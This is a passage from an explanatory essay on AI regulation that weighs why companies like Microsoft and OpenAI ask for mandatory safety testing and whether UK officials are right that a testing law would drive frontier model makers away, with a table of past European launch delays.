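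Some evidence suggests that Smith means it. He has asked for much the same thing for more than three years, and parts of his plan could hurt Microsoft. He suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company like his. Even Lyons, who suspects that licensing would suit large companies, does not doubt Altman's sincerity about the risks.

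Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects that Microsoft is "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft's plan fits that explanation only partly. It proposes that cloud providers check their customers' identities, which would be easier for Microsoft than for a small competitor. But it would exempt open-weight models, to spare small developers rules they cannot meet. The burden would fall on the few companies at the frontier, so Microsoft would gain most if its own models stayed behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

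A wish for predictable federal rules is probably another important reason some companies ask for mandatory testing. After the government improvised restrictions in June 2026, Smith complained that "without rules, businesses can't plan". A company can want predictability and also be sincerely concerned about harm. The motive becomes suspect when a company asks for a federal law in general but opposes each bill that would burden it. OpenAI's record looks somewhat like this, although the company also backed the 90-day voluntary review that Trump cancelled.

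None of these motives has led companies to ask for much testing of societal harm. The executive summary of Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) discusses cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of human control, but not discrimination or emotional dependence. Smith's 2023 endorsement came closest, because the senators' framework also covered AI in high-risk uses. A company can ask for tests of rare catastrophes without threatening its everyday product, but a test for emotional dependence might show that whatever keeps customers coming back is harmful.

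### Would companies leave?

In Britain the argument is about access to models made in other countries. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. Within days the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law requiring it could leave the country without frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He argued that having rules but no one to regulate would be as bad as a race with no rules. He also thinks a British law can achieve little while development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

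Officials also fear that a new regulator could cost the AI Security Institute its early access to American models. This worry is serious because the institute relies on developers' cooperation to learn about dangerous abilities before the public does. Yet in September the AI minister had told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

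Lyons claims that European rules have delayed product launches but names no examples. The rules have delayed several launches, though none because of a compulsory test of an AI model.

| Product | Reason for the delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data | Service returned after four weeks, with better privacy notices and an age check |
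| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator had not seen a risk assessment | Launched about a month late, with more controls for users |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU, 2024 | Apple cited competition law | Arrived about five months after its American launch |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable regulation | The licence excluded developers based in the EU |

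The threat of withdrawal is therefore real, but companies have usually come back. In both privacy cases, a regulator made a specific demand and got improvements within weeks. In May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate for a licensing system, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

Britain, with about 69 million people, has less bargaining power than the EU, with 450 million, so Reynolds may be right about a demanding law on frontier models. His argument is much weaker for finished consumer products. If the maker of a companion app withdrew it rather than test it for dependence, British teenagers would lose one app, and businesses and the AI Security Institute could still use its underlying model.
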